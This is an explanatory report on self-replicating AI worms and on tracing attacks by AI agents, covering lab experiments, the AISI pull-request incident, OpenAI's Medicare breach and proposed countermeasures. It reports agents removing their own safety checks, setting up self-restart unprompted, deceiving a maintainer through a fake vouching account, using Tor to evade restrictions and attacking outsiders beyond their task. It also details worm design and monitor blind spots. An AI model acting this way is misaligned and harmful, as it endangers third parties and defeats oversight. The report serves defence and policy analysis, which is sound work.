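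The best evidence that the worm can retake machines comes from a run that the researchers left out of their results. They had accidentally included a file of administrator passwords with the worm. The copies found the passwords, shared them and spread quickly. After 80 hours the researchers stopped the worm by hand but missed one copy, which still had the passwords and spread through the network again. In two other cases, the agent had, without being instructed to, set up a copy to restart if somebody stopped it.

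That run was a harsh test because the passwords still worked after the interruption, when a response team would have changed them. Nobody has tested whether the worm could retake machines whose owners had removed it, changed the passwords and fixed the weakness it came through.

### Did the worm really have no off switch?

Guan and colleagues write that the worm's design leaves no single point of control whose removal would halt it. When the worm captures a machine with a graphics processor, it sets up the model there. Copies on other machines can't run the model, so they send their queries to a machine that can. If that machine fails, they switch to another.

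In the main runs, however, each copy sent its queries to the copy that had launched it, which passed them on to its own parent, and so on back to the first machine. That machine forwarded them to the shared pool through a single load balancer, a program that distributes work among servers. Switching off either the first machine or the load balancer would have cut every copy off from the model. The researchers chose this arrangement to save hardware, and a finished worm would not necessarily have the same weakness. But both stayed on throughout the runs that produced the headline figures, so those runs can't confirm that the worm would survive without them.

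In a separate test of local installation, the team gave the agent administrator passwords for the five machines with graphics processors and had it try 32 times to set up the model and start a copy that used it. The agent succeeded in 68.8% of attempts, compared with 93.8% when the copy could use a model elsewhere. Most of the difference arose because the software that runs the model was hard to install.

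In an average run, the worm captured three or four of the five machines with graphics processors. If it had set up the model on 68.8% of those, about two or three machines would have been running the model for all the others. The paper claims that the worm would survive the loss of "any subset" of captured machines, but this cannot be true of a subset that includes every machine running the model. Defenders could have stopped the worm by finding and shutting down those two or three machines and blocking queries to any model outside the network, without having to find all 20 copies at once.

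There would be far more such machines on the internet. Guan and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's accounts and reported prices that the company shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre graphics processors in four years, most with enough memory to run their model. A worm would need very few. But these processors cost roughly $25,000 to $40,000 each, and many belong to cloud companies and research centres whose staff can disconnect a machine. That makes them easier to deal with than the old household routers that the FBI had to clean one by one.

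Palisade's experiment supplies some of the evidence missing from the Toronto work. Each copy of the worm ran a model on the machine it had just captured and could use that model to attack the next one, so the whole cycle has worked, at least on a short chain of vulnerable machines. Neither experiment gave the worm a way to make money. A criminal who wanted to rent out the infected machines or collect stolen files would need a connection back from them, which defenders could try to take over as they did with earlier botnets. Someone who only wanted to destroy data, as NotPetya's operators did, would not need that connection.

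An off switch inside the program looks much less promising. The Toronto researchers built some limits into the worm, including a list of machines it was not supposed to attack and a check that it was running inside the laboratory. Several times, the agent rewrote the list or removed the check when one got in its way. WannaCry's kill switch worked because every copy ran the same test. An agent that can edit its own code might delete such a test, or fix the kind of weakness that Sality kept for two decades.

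The limits that held were network filters on the physical computers that hosted the virtual machines. These filters were outside the worm's reach, and no copy got past them. Every machine on the Toronto network could contact every other, so the experiment didn't measure how much segmenting the network would have slowed the worm.

### Tracing a worm that can edit its own logs

The Toronto worm reported its actions to a central database, which let the team draw a family tree of the copies in every run. However, the reporting code was part of the worm, so a copy that altered itself might also have altered or stopped its reports. After each run, the researchers therefore used a separate program to log in to every machine and look for running copies and traces of copies that had stopped. Another program tested from outside whether the worm had full control. The published totals include only the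 infections on which the reports and the checks agreed.

Investigators of a real outbreak would have the same problem, because a worm with full control of a machine can change that machine's records. They would need logs stored somewhere else, such as the network connection records that Xie and colleagues' backwards walks use.

The worm's need for a model creates an additional trail. A new copy of an ordinary worm doesn't need to contact the machine it came from. In the main Toronto runs, every copy kept sending queries to the machine that infected it, so anyone who traced the queries back would have reached the first machine. In the full design, a copy may query any machine that runs the model. The trail would then lead to the machines running the model instead of the origin, making it less useful for finding who released the worm but more useful for stopping it.

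The worm was easy to recognise in other ways. Infected machines called back on unusual network ports, and the copies added their own login keys and tried the same passwords on one machine after another. Guan and colleagues warn that these patterns were consistent only because the researchers deliberately gave the worm no means of concealment. A real attacker could have the model erase logs or imitate normal traffic. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* therefore treats the experiment as stronger evidence that the worm can adapt than that it can hide.

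Hiding the queries would be harder. Encryption would conceal their content, but a network monitor could still detect an office printer sending hundreds of requests to a machine with a graphics processor. The Toronto worm also kept notes on its plans, the commands it had tried and the passwords it had found, and it passed each new copy the remaining targets. Investigators who recovered these notes might have a fuller account of an attack than older worms left, but they would need to be as wary of it as of the logs.

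None of this identifies a person. Anthropic had account records for the hackers who misused Claude Code in 2025, but there are no such records for a worm that runs an open-weight model, because it doesn't need an account with an AI company. Even if investigators found the first infected machine, they would still have to work out who had broken into it.

### TV boxes and other household devices

The Toronto worm needed graphics processors that few homes or small offices have. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published by Anthropic on 12 October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) argue that a worm might not need them. They think small models may be only months away from spreading across cheap internet-connected devices such as TV boxes and smart ovens. They expect such a worm to grow slowly, taking days to double, but to be hard to shut down because it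 would have no central point.

Their evidence comes from separate tests. In one, they divided a version of Google's Gemma 4, a model with 26 billion parameters (the numbers in its weights), among 15 Android TV boxes. Each box cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. No single box could hold the model, but together they could run it.

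Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, reports that the 15 boxes ran the model at 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 tokens a day. A token is a word or part of one. If an attack takes 300 queries and the model writes 500 tokens in reply to each, the boxes would need about four and a half days for one attack, not counting the time they spend reading. This fits Anthropic's estimate of a doubling time of days, though doubling might take longer than that with a model of this size.

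Splitting a model among many devices also makes it fragile. If each box holds a different piece, the model stops whenever any box is off. If each of 15 boxes is on 95% of the time, all 15 would be on together only about 46% of the time (0.95^15). A worm could keep spare copies of each piece, but it would then need more boxes. Few homes have 15, and connecting boxes in different homes would require getting through the routers between them.

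In a second test, on unfamiliar hardware, a model with 9 billion parameters set up a working AI model on eight of the nine types of device that Zhou and Freeman tried. Older malware for such devices usually needs someone to prepare a version for each type of processor. An AI-driven worm might work out the installation by itself, so an unusual device would no longer be safe just because nobody had written malware for it.

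In a third test, the researchers put a worm on one of eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. The worm had to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. Nolan reports that GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. When each copy left notes for the next, these smaller models' success rate at the setup step rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

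Nobody has combined these results in one worm. The model that could spread was larger than those meant for household devices, which could not yet spread. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records the objection that the controlling model ran elsewhere during the tests. If so, the worm in the third test had a central point, like the one in the main Toronto runs.

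| Experiment | Where the model directing the attacks ran | Targets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade Research | Outside at first, then on the captured machines | A chain of machines with planted flaws | 6% to 33% of attempts with open-weight models, up to 81% with hosted ones |
| Guan and colleagues | In a shared pool outside the target network | 33 machines, all vulnerable | Copies on 20.4 machines on average after seven days |
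| Zhou and Freeman | Away from the target devices, according to critics | Eight simulated devices that required no login | All eight reached in four of five trials |

If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2 on a simplified test by the end of 2026. Even then, a small model would have to break into real devices and run fast enough on them to be useful to an attacker.

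### File size, traffic and easy targets

Many security specialists doubt that a worm would carry its own model. Gadget Review's *Why Your Local AI Just Learned to Self-Replicate* argues that staff on a company network would quickly notice a 100-gigabyte transfer, and that traditional malware spreads more efficiently. The Slammer worm, for example, fitted in a single packet. Transferring 100 gigabytes takes at least 13 minutes at a typical office speed of one gigabit a second, and about 11 hours over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits a second.

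Smaller models weaken this objection but don't remove it. Compression to four bits per parameter, which is common, shrinks a 26-billion-parameter model to about 13 gigabytes. The same home connection could send that in an hour and a half, and householders rarely monitor their traffic. But even a 9-billion-parameter model would take up at least 4.5 gigabytes, more than the memory of one of Anthropic's TV boxes. Saxton tried a one-billion-parameter model on a small computer with 4 gigabytes of memory and told it to control three household devices. It tried to switch on a garage light that didn't exist. One informal test proves little, but it illustrates why a model that fits easily on a cheap device may not be able to run an attack.

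A worm could also avoid sending the model from victim to victim. In the Toronto design, machines without a graphics processor never receive it. Zhou and Freeman suggest that a worm could download the weights from a public website for each new victim, which would look much like any other download. The worm would then depend on the company that runs the website, which could log or refuse the requests.

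*Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay on agents such as OpenClaw, describes the opposite design, in which an agent consists of a few small text files and uses a model that runs elsewhere. The essay argues that such agents could copy themselves far more easily than a model could, but would rely more on outside resources. An attacker therefore has to choose between a worm that is easy to move and a bulkier one that doesn't depend on somebody else's model.

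Critics also object that the targets were too easy. Palisade had planted the flaws, and every machine in the Toronto network had at least one weakness and no active defences. Zhou and Freeman left open a port that controlled the devices without a login, so they describe their results as an upper bound. Nolan quotes Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, who wrote that Anthropic had "engineered" its experiment to succeed and still hadn't demonstrated what the headline claimed. Kurtzer added that the researchers' own software had started the agents and told them to spread.

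His point about the missing login is weaker than it looks, because many of the real TV boxes that Kimwolf took over didn't require one either. But Kimwolf first had to get inside each home network, whereas Anthropic's test began with the worm already inside.

The objection is stronger for company networks. Guan and colleagues chose the weaknesses in their test from official lists of those that attackers exploit, but real networks don't have one on every machine. If only one machine in ten were vulnerable, the worm might spend most of its time on the other nine. Each could take as many queries as a vulnerable one, so reaching half of the vulnerable machines might take closer to 50 days than five. The failed attempts would also give security software, which the Toronto machines didn't have, much more to detect.

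The Decoder notes that Palisade tested the agents' ability to self-replicate, not their tendency to do so. Because researchers told the agents to spread, the experiments provide very little evidence about whether a model would start copying itself without instructions. This limitation hardly matters for tracing and shutting down a criminal's worm, since a criminal would give the instruction.

Criminals might have little reason to build such a worm, though. In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) considers the threat less novel than it seems. Kimwolf added two million devices in a couple of days without any AI model, while a worm that started on one device and doubled every three days would need about two months to reach that number. The experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more concerned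 about criminals using AI agents to automate known techniques. Such an attacker can keep the model on a rented server and send only small programs to the victims, which is quicker but gives police a server to look for.

The researchers mostly reply that these obstacles will shrink. Guan and colleagues expect the five days to become shorter as models and hardware improve. According to Gadget Review, Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade has said that the world is rapidly approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. The rise from around 5% to 81% in one year supports the view that models are becoming much better attackers, but it doesn't support Ladish's claim about shutdown, because Palisade did not measure how well the copies survive when somebody tries to remove them.

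### No confirmed case outside a laboratory

No confirmed case of a worm spreading with its own AI model seems to have become public by early December 2026. In May, security expert Jamieson O'Reilly said he knew of nobody who had done this with locally run models outside a laboratory, according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. In October, Zhou and Freeman wrote they did not yet have a "full rogue replicator" even in their own tests. LameHug, the 2025 malware found in Ukraine, relied on a hosted model and didn't spread by itself.

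Responders would probably recognise such a worm on a machine that ran the model, because they would find several gigabytes of weights that the owner had never installed. If the infected machine only sent queries to a model on another machine, they could more easily mistake the worm for an ordinary infection. To tell the difference, they would have to notice the queries and trace them to the machine running the model.

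## Tracing software that AI agents write and deliver, 2025 to 2026

To trace an ordinary worm, investigators find a machine and then the person who used it. When an AI agent writes harmful code and delivers it through an online account, they also have to work out which agent used the account, which model it ran on, who started it and what that person asked for. In two cases from mid-2026, an agent attacked outsiders nobody had asked it to attack. Both agents belonged to organisations that kept detailed records and eventually admitted what had happened, so tracing a criminal's agent would probably be harder.

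### From the code back to the request

| What the investigator looks for | Useful records | Who holds them | What can break the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harmful code | Each version, with its time of submission | The code-hosting site, the victim | The sender swaps in a harmless version |
| The account that delivered it | Sign-up email, login times and internet addresses | The site, the email provider | Tor, invented names, stolen or shared accounts |
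| The agent behind the account | The commands it ran and the text it read and wrote | Whoever runs the agent | Several agents share an account, or nobody kept a log |
| The model and its provider | Requests, replies and the customer's details | The AI provider | The model is open-weight, or the provider has deleted the requests |
| The person who deployed the agent | Payments, contracts, staff logins | The provider, the person's employer | Resellers and stolen keys |
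| What that person asked for | The written instructions | The person or employer, sometimes the provider | The instructions never mention an attack |

The hardest step is usually linking the account to the agent. A code-hosting site such as GitHub can tell that somebody logged in and uploaded a file, but its login records don't include the name of a model. The AI provider knows what text its model produced for a customer, but the agent's commands run on the customer's machines, so the provider may not know which outside accounts the agent used. An investigator could connect the two by asking AI providers to search their records for the account's name or a distinctive line of code, but this works only if the investigator asks the right provider while it still has the text. Anthropic didn't need this step for the Claude Code campaign of 2025 because it noticed the requests first.

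### The pull request of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it was testing whether agents could retrieve a hidden piece of data from a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), open internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time but no longer is.

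One agent, running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, noticed that a domain name in the simulated network's records also appeared in a real developer's email address. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, it wrongly concluded that infecting this developer's software would get it into the target system. It opened a GitHub account under an invented name and sent the developer's project a pull request (a proposed code change) that contained a program for installing malware.

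Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas who had nothing to do with the test, spotted the malware and warned the maintainer. The agent edited the code to look harmless and said the earlier version was left over from private testing. It then used a second invented account, posing as a user of the software, to vouch for the first. Demir told Reuters that he began to doubt his conclusion and didn't realise he was arguing with an AI agent. He ran the code in an isolated system, used Claude to help him evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer rejected the change. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the whole attempt lasted 34 hours.

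People had used the same trick before. In 2024, developers discovered that a contributor calling himself Jia Tan had spent more than two years gaining the trust of the maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, to plant a back door in it. Other accounts, probably also fake, had pressed the maintainer to accept help. The agent was much clumsier, but an attacker who can try this in a day and a half can fail at many projects and keep trying others.

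### How AISI found it and cleaned up

AISI learned of the attack from its own security monitoring, not from GitHub or Demir. On the morning of 28 July, the monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, the anonymity network. The agent was using Tor, which hid its location from GitHub, to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. The evaluation team started reading the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the pull request. AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, according to its *Incident Report*, published a week later. The behaviour had begun on 25 July, so it had gone on for up to three days.

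This speed was possible because the transcripts recorded what each agent read, wrote and did. AISI reviewed all 122 runs of the exercise, which tested seven models, and found 19 actions outside the test's limits in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has since scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour.

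GitHub's own records would have been a poor substitute. One agent posted public messages there offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used these instructions, so in GitHub's records, the actions of several agents would have looked like those of one user. An investigator who started from the pull request would have had an invented name, an email address created for the purpose and connections that led into Tor.

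Cleanup was fairly easy because nobody had accepted the code. GitHub helped AISI remove what the agents had left on the site and notify the users the agents had interacted with. AISI contacted the other people affected and suspended its staff's access to four models. AISI found no real-world harm. If the maintainer had merged the change, every user who installed the next version might have needed to remove it, as with the infected npm packages of 2025.

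Even when an attack is fully documented, people can disagree about whose attack it was. The Record describes the culprit as an AI agent built by Anthropic. Anthropic trained the model, but AISI set the task, switched off the filters and connected the agent to the internet. Lin's problem of the sponsor applies here too, with a developer and a tester in place of a crime group and a state. People will look to Anthropic if they want the model retrained, and to AISI if they want to know who should have been watching the agent.

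### Whether to believe an agent's stated reasons

The instructions explain only part of what happened. AISI hadn't asked the agents to deceive anyone, only to solve the challenge, but it also hadn't told them to leave real people alone. In some runs it had given them the instructions for an easier version of the range, which made the challenge look impossible to solve by permitted means. But agents also misbehaved in some runs that were configured correctly.

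Investigators had the model's reasoning in writing, whereas in most attacks by people they have to infer the attacker's thinking. Mythos 5 had called its targets "personas", which suggests an honest mistake about whether they were real. In October, AISI (2026) published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* and a longer technical study that tested this explanation.

Software for long tasks periodically replaces an agent's history with a summary. For that study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let Mythos 5 continue the task, with another program simulating the internet's responses, or asked it directly about the maintainer. When asked directly, it usually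 answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds once about four statements had been added. When it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 statements. When they also added a section headed "do not attack", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

So the claim that the targets were simulated doesn't explain the attack very well, because removing the grounds for that claim changed the model's answers but barely changed its behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, and six of the seven models in this comparison showed a similar gap between answers and actions. In a separate set of simulations, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that the OpenAI model carried out such attacks more often than its two predecessors. All of these results come from simulations, and a model that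 recognises a simulation may behave differently outside it.

An investigator should therefore treat an agent's written reasoning much like a suspect's statement. Searching transcripts for explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems would also miss many attacks, because only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any, depending on the model. The agent's actions are better evidence. The transcript shows that it created a second account to defend the first, whatever reasons it gave.

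The gap between the request and the attack also complicates prosecution. Under the Morris ruling, prosecutors have to prove that a person intended to enter computers without permission. Someone who asks an agent to solve a puzzle or look up statistics may never have intended that. A prosecutor would have to argue that the person knew what the agent was likely to do, which is much harder to argue from a one-line instruction.

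### The Medicare breach, day by day

The second agent was working inside OpenAI without the safeguards of the company's public models. Its task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health statistics institute. Then it turned to the statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, which the agency Services Australia runs. It found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password.

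Emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament in November show how slowly the news spread. The dates below come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date in Australia | What happened | Who knew by then |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4 to 5 a.m. | The agent broke into the portal | No person, as far as the documents show |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team recorded the breach while reviewing old runs | OpenAI |
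| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emailed an inbox for security tips from the public | OpenAI, since nobody read the email that day |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Staff found the email in a daily check | Services Australia's security team |
| 14 September | The team began testing the claim, and its head alerted colleagues | The agency's technology executives |
| 15 September | The team confirmed the flaw | The same agency |
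| About 19 September | The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials | Central government |
| By 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the UN | The public |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* gives 18 June as Albanese's date for the breach. The two dates are consistent because it was still the 18th in the United States.

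About 92 days passed between the breach and the day the prime minister's office heard of it. The longest delay, up to 54 days, came before OpenAI recorded the breach, while neither it nor the agency had noticed anything. OpenAI then waited at least 29 days before sending the email, which is hard to defend, and the government took nine more days to pass the news to the prime minister's office. Albanese complained that disclosure took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

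OpenAI told the agency that its model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. It found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, taken passwords or set up a way back in. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the government confirmed the agent had accessed non-public files. Hollingworth (2026) adds in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems may have been compromised.

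OpenAI traced the commands easily once it looked, because it ran the agent, owned the model and had the log. Services Australia could not have done the same. Its logs might have shown odd commands arriving at the portal, but not that a company's research agent had sent them or that somebody had asked about medical spending.

A victim can sometimes trace much of an attack without outside help. In July 2026, OpenAI agents on a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, which reconstructed about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, according to the newsletter tl;dr sec. OpenAI noticed only well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted, according to people familiar with the investigation cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. However, Hugging Face is a technology company that was monitoring its systems, and a statistics portal is a more typical victim.

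### Recognising who wrote the code

Investigators without access to an agent's log may examine the code itself. Programmers have habits in how they name things, divide up a task or nest one instruction inside another, and software can learn to recognize them. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, in *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry* (2015), trained a program on entries to a coding contest. It then picked who wrote other entries from 1,600 candidates and was right 94% of the time. Contest entries are an easy case, because each has a single author with no reason to disguise their style.

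Programmers who want to hide can defeat authorship attribution. *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (Quiring, Maier and Rieck, 2019) describes a tool that rewrites a program without changing what it does, which cut the accuracy of attribution from 88% to 1%. Anyone can now get this kind of disguise from a language model, usually without effort, because a person who only describes what a program should do leaves few habits in the code. The Russian comments in Glassworm's code, which may have come from an AI tool, are a mild example of the problem.

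Code written by different language models can differ enough to identify the model. Bisztray and colleagues (2025), in *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, trained a classifier on C programs written by several models. It picked the right model out of five 95.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and distinguished two closely related OpenAI models with 97.6% accuracy.

For tracing, this result is useful mainly as a hint about which provider to ask. The classifier chose from a short list, and a criminal might use a model that isn't on it, or an open-weight model that someone has retrained. New model versions appear every few months, and the classifier needs fresh samples from each. Real malware also mixes code from models, people and public libraries. Even if the classifier identified the model perfectly, everyone who uses that model would still be a suspect. In the AISI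 case, the classifier would have pointed to Claude, which Demir was using too.

### Identifiers for agents

Several proposals would make agents easier to identify from the outside. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) suggest giving an identifier to each instance of a system, such as one agent working on one task, because a label that names only the model would not distinguish between its users. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Chan, Wei and colleagues, adds a way to tie an agent's actions to a person or company responsible for them, along with shared systems for reporting incidents and undoing agents' actions.

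A voluntary identifier would not have helped in the AISI case, because the agent was pretending to be two people, and GitHub's terms already require a human to register each account. AISI would have had to add the identifier to outgoing traffic at a point the agent couldn't reach, and block any traffic without one, including Tor. But such a filter could have kept the agent off GitHub even without identifiers. The only added benefit of the identifier would have been that GitHub or Demir knew whom to contact, perhaps two days before the alert.

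It would have been more useful in the Medicare case. OpenAI's public ChatGPT agent already signs its web requests so sites can verify where they come from. If the internal agent had done the same, Services Australia would still have had to notice the break-in, but every other agency could then have searched its logs for the same identifier. The government could have learned much sooner which other systems the agent had visited.

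The US standards agency NIST began work on identity and authorisation for software agents in early 2026. Its concept paper deals mostly with agents that organisations run on their own systems. In it, NIST asks how to give each agent separate credentials, limit what it may do and record its actions. Separate credentials would help an employer tell its agents apart, but they would not cover an account that an agent opens under a false name on somebody else's website.

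Identifiers are of limited use for attribution because criminals won't register their agents. Websites could refuse unregistered agents, but these can pose as people, so a site would have to make its users prove that they are human. That would be hardest on the many open-source contributors who work under pseudonyms, some for good reasons. Identifiers are better suited to organisations like AISI and OpenAI, which were responsible for both of these incidents and would have registered their agents.

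Attackers can also steal and misuse an agent's identifier if it is just a secret stored in a file, much as Shai-Hulud used stolen npm tokens to spread. A stolen identifier is arguably worse than none, because it leads investigators to an innocent company. Identifiers that expire within minutes or work only on one machine reduce this risk, but an intruder who controls the machine can still use them there.

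### Signatures and checks on publishers

A digital signature on software shows which key was used to sign the file, but not that the file is safe or that the key's holder is who they claim to be. Mythos 5 could have signed its malicious code with a key registered to the developer it invented, and the signature would have been valid.

Public logs of signatures would have helped a little more, because the agent rewrote its code history when Demir challenged it. If a log that nobody can edit had held a fingerprint of each version, the maintainer could have seen at once that the code had changed after the complaint, although a fingerprint doesn't preserve the old code.

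GitHub could also have checked who was behind the accounts, for example by requiring a phone number or identity document. That would probably have stopped this agent, or at least the second account, but not a criminal who buys old accounts with a convincing history. In practice, the defence that worked was a person reading the code, and AISI admits that the outcome was close in several cases.

None of this applies to the Medicare portal, because the agent published nothing there. It sent commands to a server with a flaw, and only fixing the flaw or restricting the agent would have prevented that.

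### Keeping logs and searching them

Both traces depended on saved transcripts. Outside customers can't count on having these, because AI providers commonly delete the text of business customers' requests after about a month, and under some contracts they keep none of it. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach in its own records. If an outside customer's agent had broken into the portal, a provider with a 30-day limit could have deleted the evidence before anyone looked.

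Logs are of little use unless someone searches them thoroughly, as Anthropic found with its own tests. In July 2026 it searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. It missed a set of transcripts, and a fourth case, from January, came to light only in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the wider search that followed. A first scan checked 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The review found no other cases as serious as the first four.

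Searching for one account name or piece of code would be far simpler than this search for misconduct of any kind. But software that reads transcripts can miss misconduct, as Järviniemi and colleagues point out. In an earlier incident at Anthropic, a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. AISI's alert came from a simpler check on network traffic, which didn't depend on what the agent wrote. AISI is now adding monitoring that can flag or block an action while a test is running.

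These logs are also a serious threat to privacy. People tell AI systems about their illnesses, their legal troubles and their employers' secrets, and keeping logs longer gives thieves and governments more to take. AISI and Anthropic handled this by letting a few researchers on each side read the full transcripts and giving a larger group versions without the sensitive details. Anthropic has also given METR, an independent evaluation group, access to transcripts and staff for a review of Anthropic's own incidents. Such arrangements are easier to make for test runs than for customers' conversations.

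As a compromise, an AI provider could adapt the approach of the hash-based router logs of 2001, deleting the text of its model's replies after a month and keeping only fingerprints of any code in them. Police with a malicious file could then ask which account had received it, and nobody could read other customers' conversations in the log. However, changing a single character in the file would prevent a match with a simple fingerprint, and looser fingerprints that tolerate small edits would produce false matches and reveal more about the text. Fingerprints would have added nothing in the two cases of 2026, since AISI and OpenAI had full transcripts.

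### A duty to report

AISI voluntarily disclosed its incident a week after the alert. OpenAI has been less consistent. Nolan (2026) reports in *Fortune* that a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year, and that the company confirmed the incident only after Reuters broke the story. Australian officials knew that OpenAI's agents could cause trouble, because the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice about the Hugging Face incident on 24 July. The Medicare breach had happened five weeks before that notice, and the government did not receive the email until seven weeks after it.

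Existing reporting laws would have been little help. Australia's data-breach rules require the organisation that holds personal information to report a breach, but only when it is likely to cause serious harm. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. It defines such incidents mainly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, so an intruder reading program files on a statistics server would probably not qualify.

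If OpenAI had been required to warn system owners within 72 hours of finding out that its agents had entered their systems, it would have sent the email by 15 August, saving at least 26 of the 92 days. A 15-day limit would have saved 14. Neither limit would have shortened the first 54 days, because both start only at discovery. Such a limit may even delay discovery, since a company that must report whatever it finds has a reason not to look very hard. A law could counter this by also requiring developers to check their agents' logs at set intervals, such as weekly.

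Where a company sends its report matters as well as how soon it must send it. OpenAI's warning sat unread for almost 36 hours in an inbox meant for tips from the public, and news of a breach by an AI company's agent then took more than a week to move up through one agency. A report sent to the national response team at the same time would have reached people who could ask the other agencies to check their systems. The report should stay confidential until the system's owner has fixed the flaw. In September, Australian officials feared that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. Information Age reports that the Australian government intends to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

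## Proposals for stopping a self-spreading AI program, 2025 to 2026

AISI ended its agents' attacks by stopping the runs and isolating its own test machines. Nobody could stop a worm this way if it ran an open-weight model on stolen hardware and needed no orders. It would have no command channel to take over, and arresting its author would leave every copy running. Proposals range from dividing up office networks to detonating nuclear warheads in space. Researchers have tested hardly any of them against an AI-driven worm, so most of the evidence comes from older outbreaks and from reasoning about what such a worm would need.

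The table compares the less drastic proposals. The speeds exclude the time needed to find the infected machines, the file or the flaw, which could be much longer.

| Off switch | What it acts on | How fast | Who could order it | What it would break | How the worm could adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separating networks | Paths between machines | Minutes if prepared, months if not | The network's owner | Shared files, printing, backups | Use passwords that work across the barriers |
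| Quarantine by internet providers | The connection of an infected home or office | Minutes to days | The provider | Phone calls, alarms and work over that connection | Send less traffic, spread inside the home |
| Shutting off graphics processors | Machines that run the model | Minutes at a cloud company, longer elsewhere | The cloud company, the owner or a court | Other work on the same machines | Set up the model on spare machines |
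| Blocking model downloads | The file a new copy needs | Minutes | The company that runs the website | Other people's use of the model | Copy the file from another victim |
| Automatic patching | Software flaws | Hours to months | The software maker and the owner | Programs that don't work with the update | Use weak passwords and bad settings |
| Off switch in a hosted model | The provider's servers | Minutes | The provider | Other customers' work, if the whole model stops | Move to another model |
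| Off switch in an open-weight model | Copies that still contain the switch | Depends on how the order reaches them | Whoever holds the secret | Honest users' systems | Remove the switch before release |

### Separating networks and quarantining homes

Guan and colleagues describe their undivided Toronto network as a worst case. They recommend dividing networks into small segments and adopting "zero trust", which requires a machine to prove its identity and permissions for every request, even from inside the office.

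The barriers don't have to be perfect. Suppose an infection in one segment leads, on average, to infections in *k* others. If *k* is below 1, the outbreak dies out after an expected total of

1 / (1 − *k*)

segments. That is ten segments if *k* is 0.9 and two if it is 0.5. If *k* is above 1, the worm can go on to reach most of the company. This is encouraging, because an AI-driven worm may well find a way through some barriers. But one administrator's password that works in every segment could push *k* far above 1, and the Toronto copies shared the passwords they found.

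A company can disconnect an infected office in minutes, but it can't redesign its network during an outbreak. Most homes have no network staff, so the internet provider could restrict an infected customer's connection to software updates and instructions for cleaning the device.

Quarantine works only to the extent that providers take part. Suppose a household worm doubles every three days, and half of all infected homes have a provider that cuts them off almost immediately. Only the other half can infect anyone else, so the doubling time rises to six days. If 90% of infected homes have such a provider, it rises to 30 days. The worm still grows until it runs out of targets or somebody cleans the devices on the remaining networks. As with filtering forged addresses, much of the benefit would go to other networks, so providers would have little reason to pay for quarantine.

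Quarantine is also imprecise. A provider usually sees one address for a whole household, so it may not know whether the TV box or the laptop is infected. It also can't stop the TV box from infecting a photo frame in the same home. If the household's phone or medical alarm uses the same connection, a mistaken quarantine could be dangerous, so the provider would have to keep those services working.

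### Cutting off the hardware
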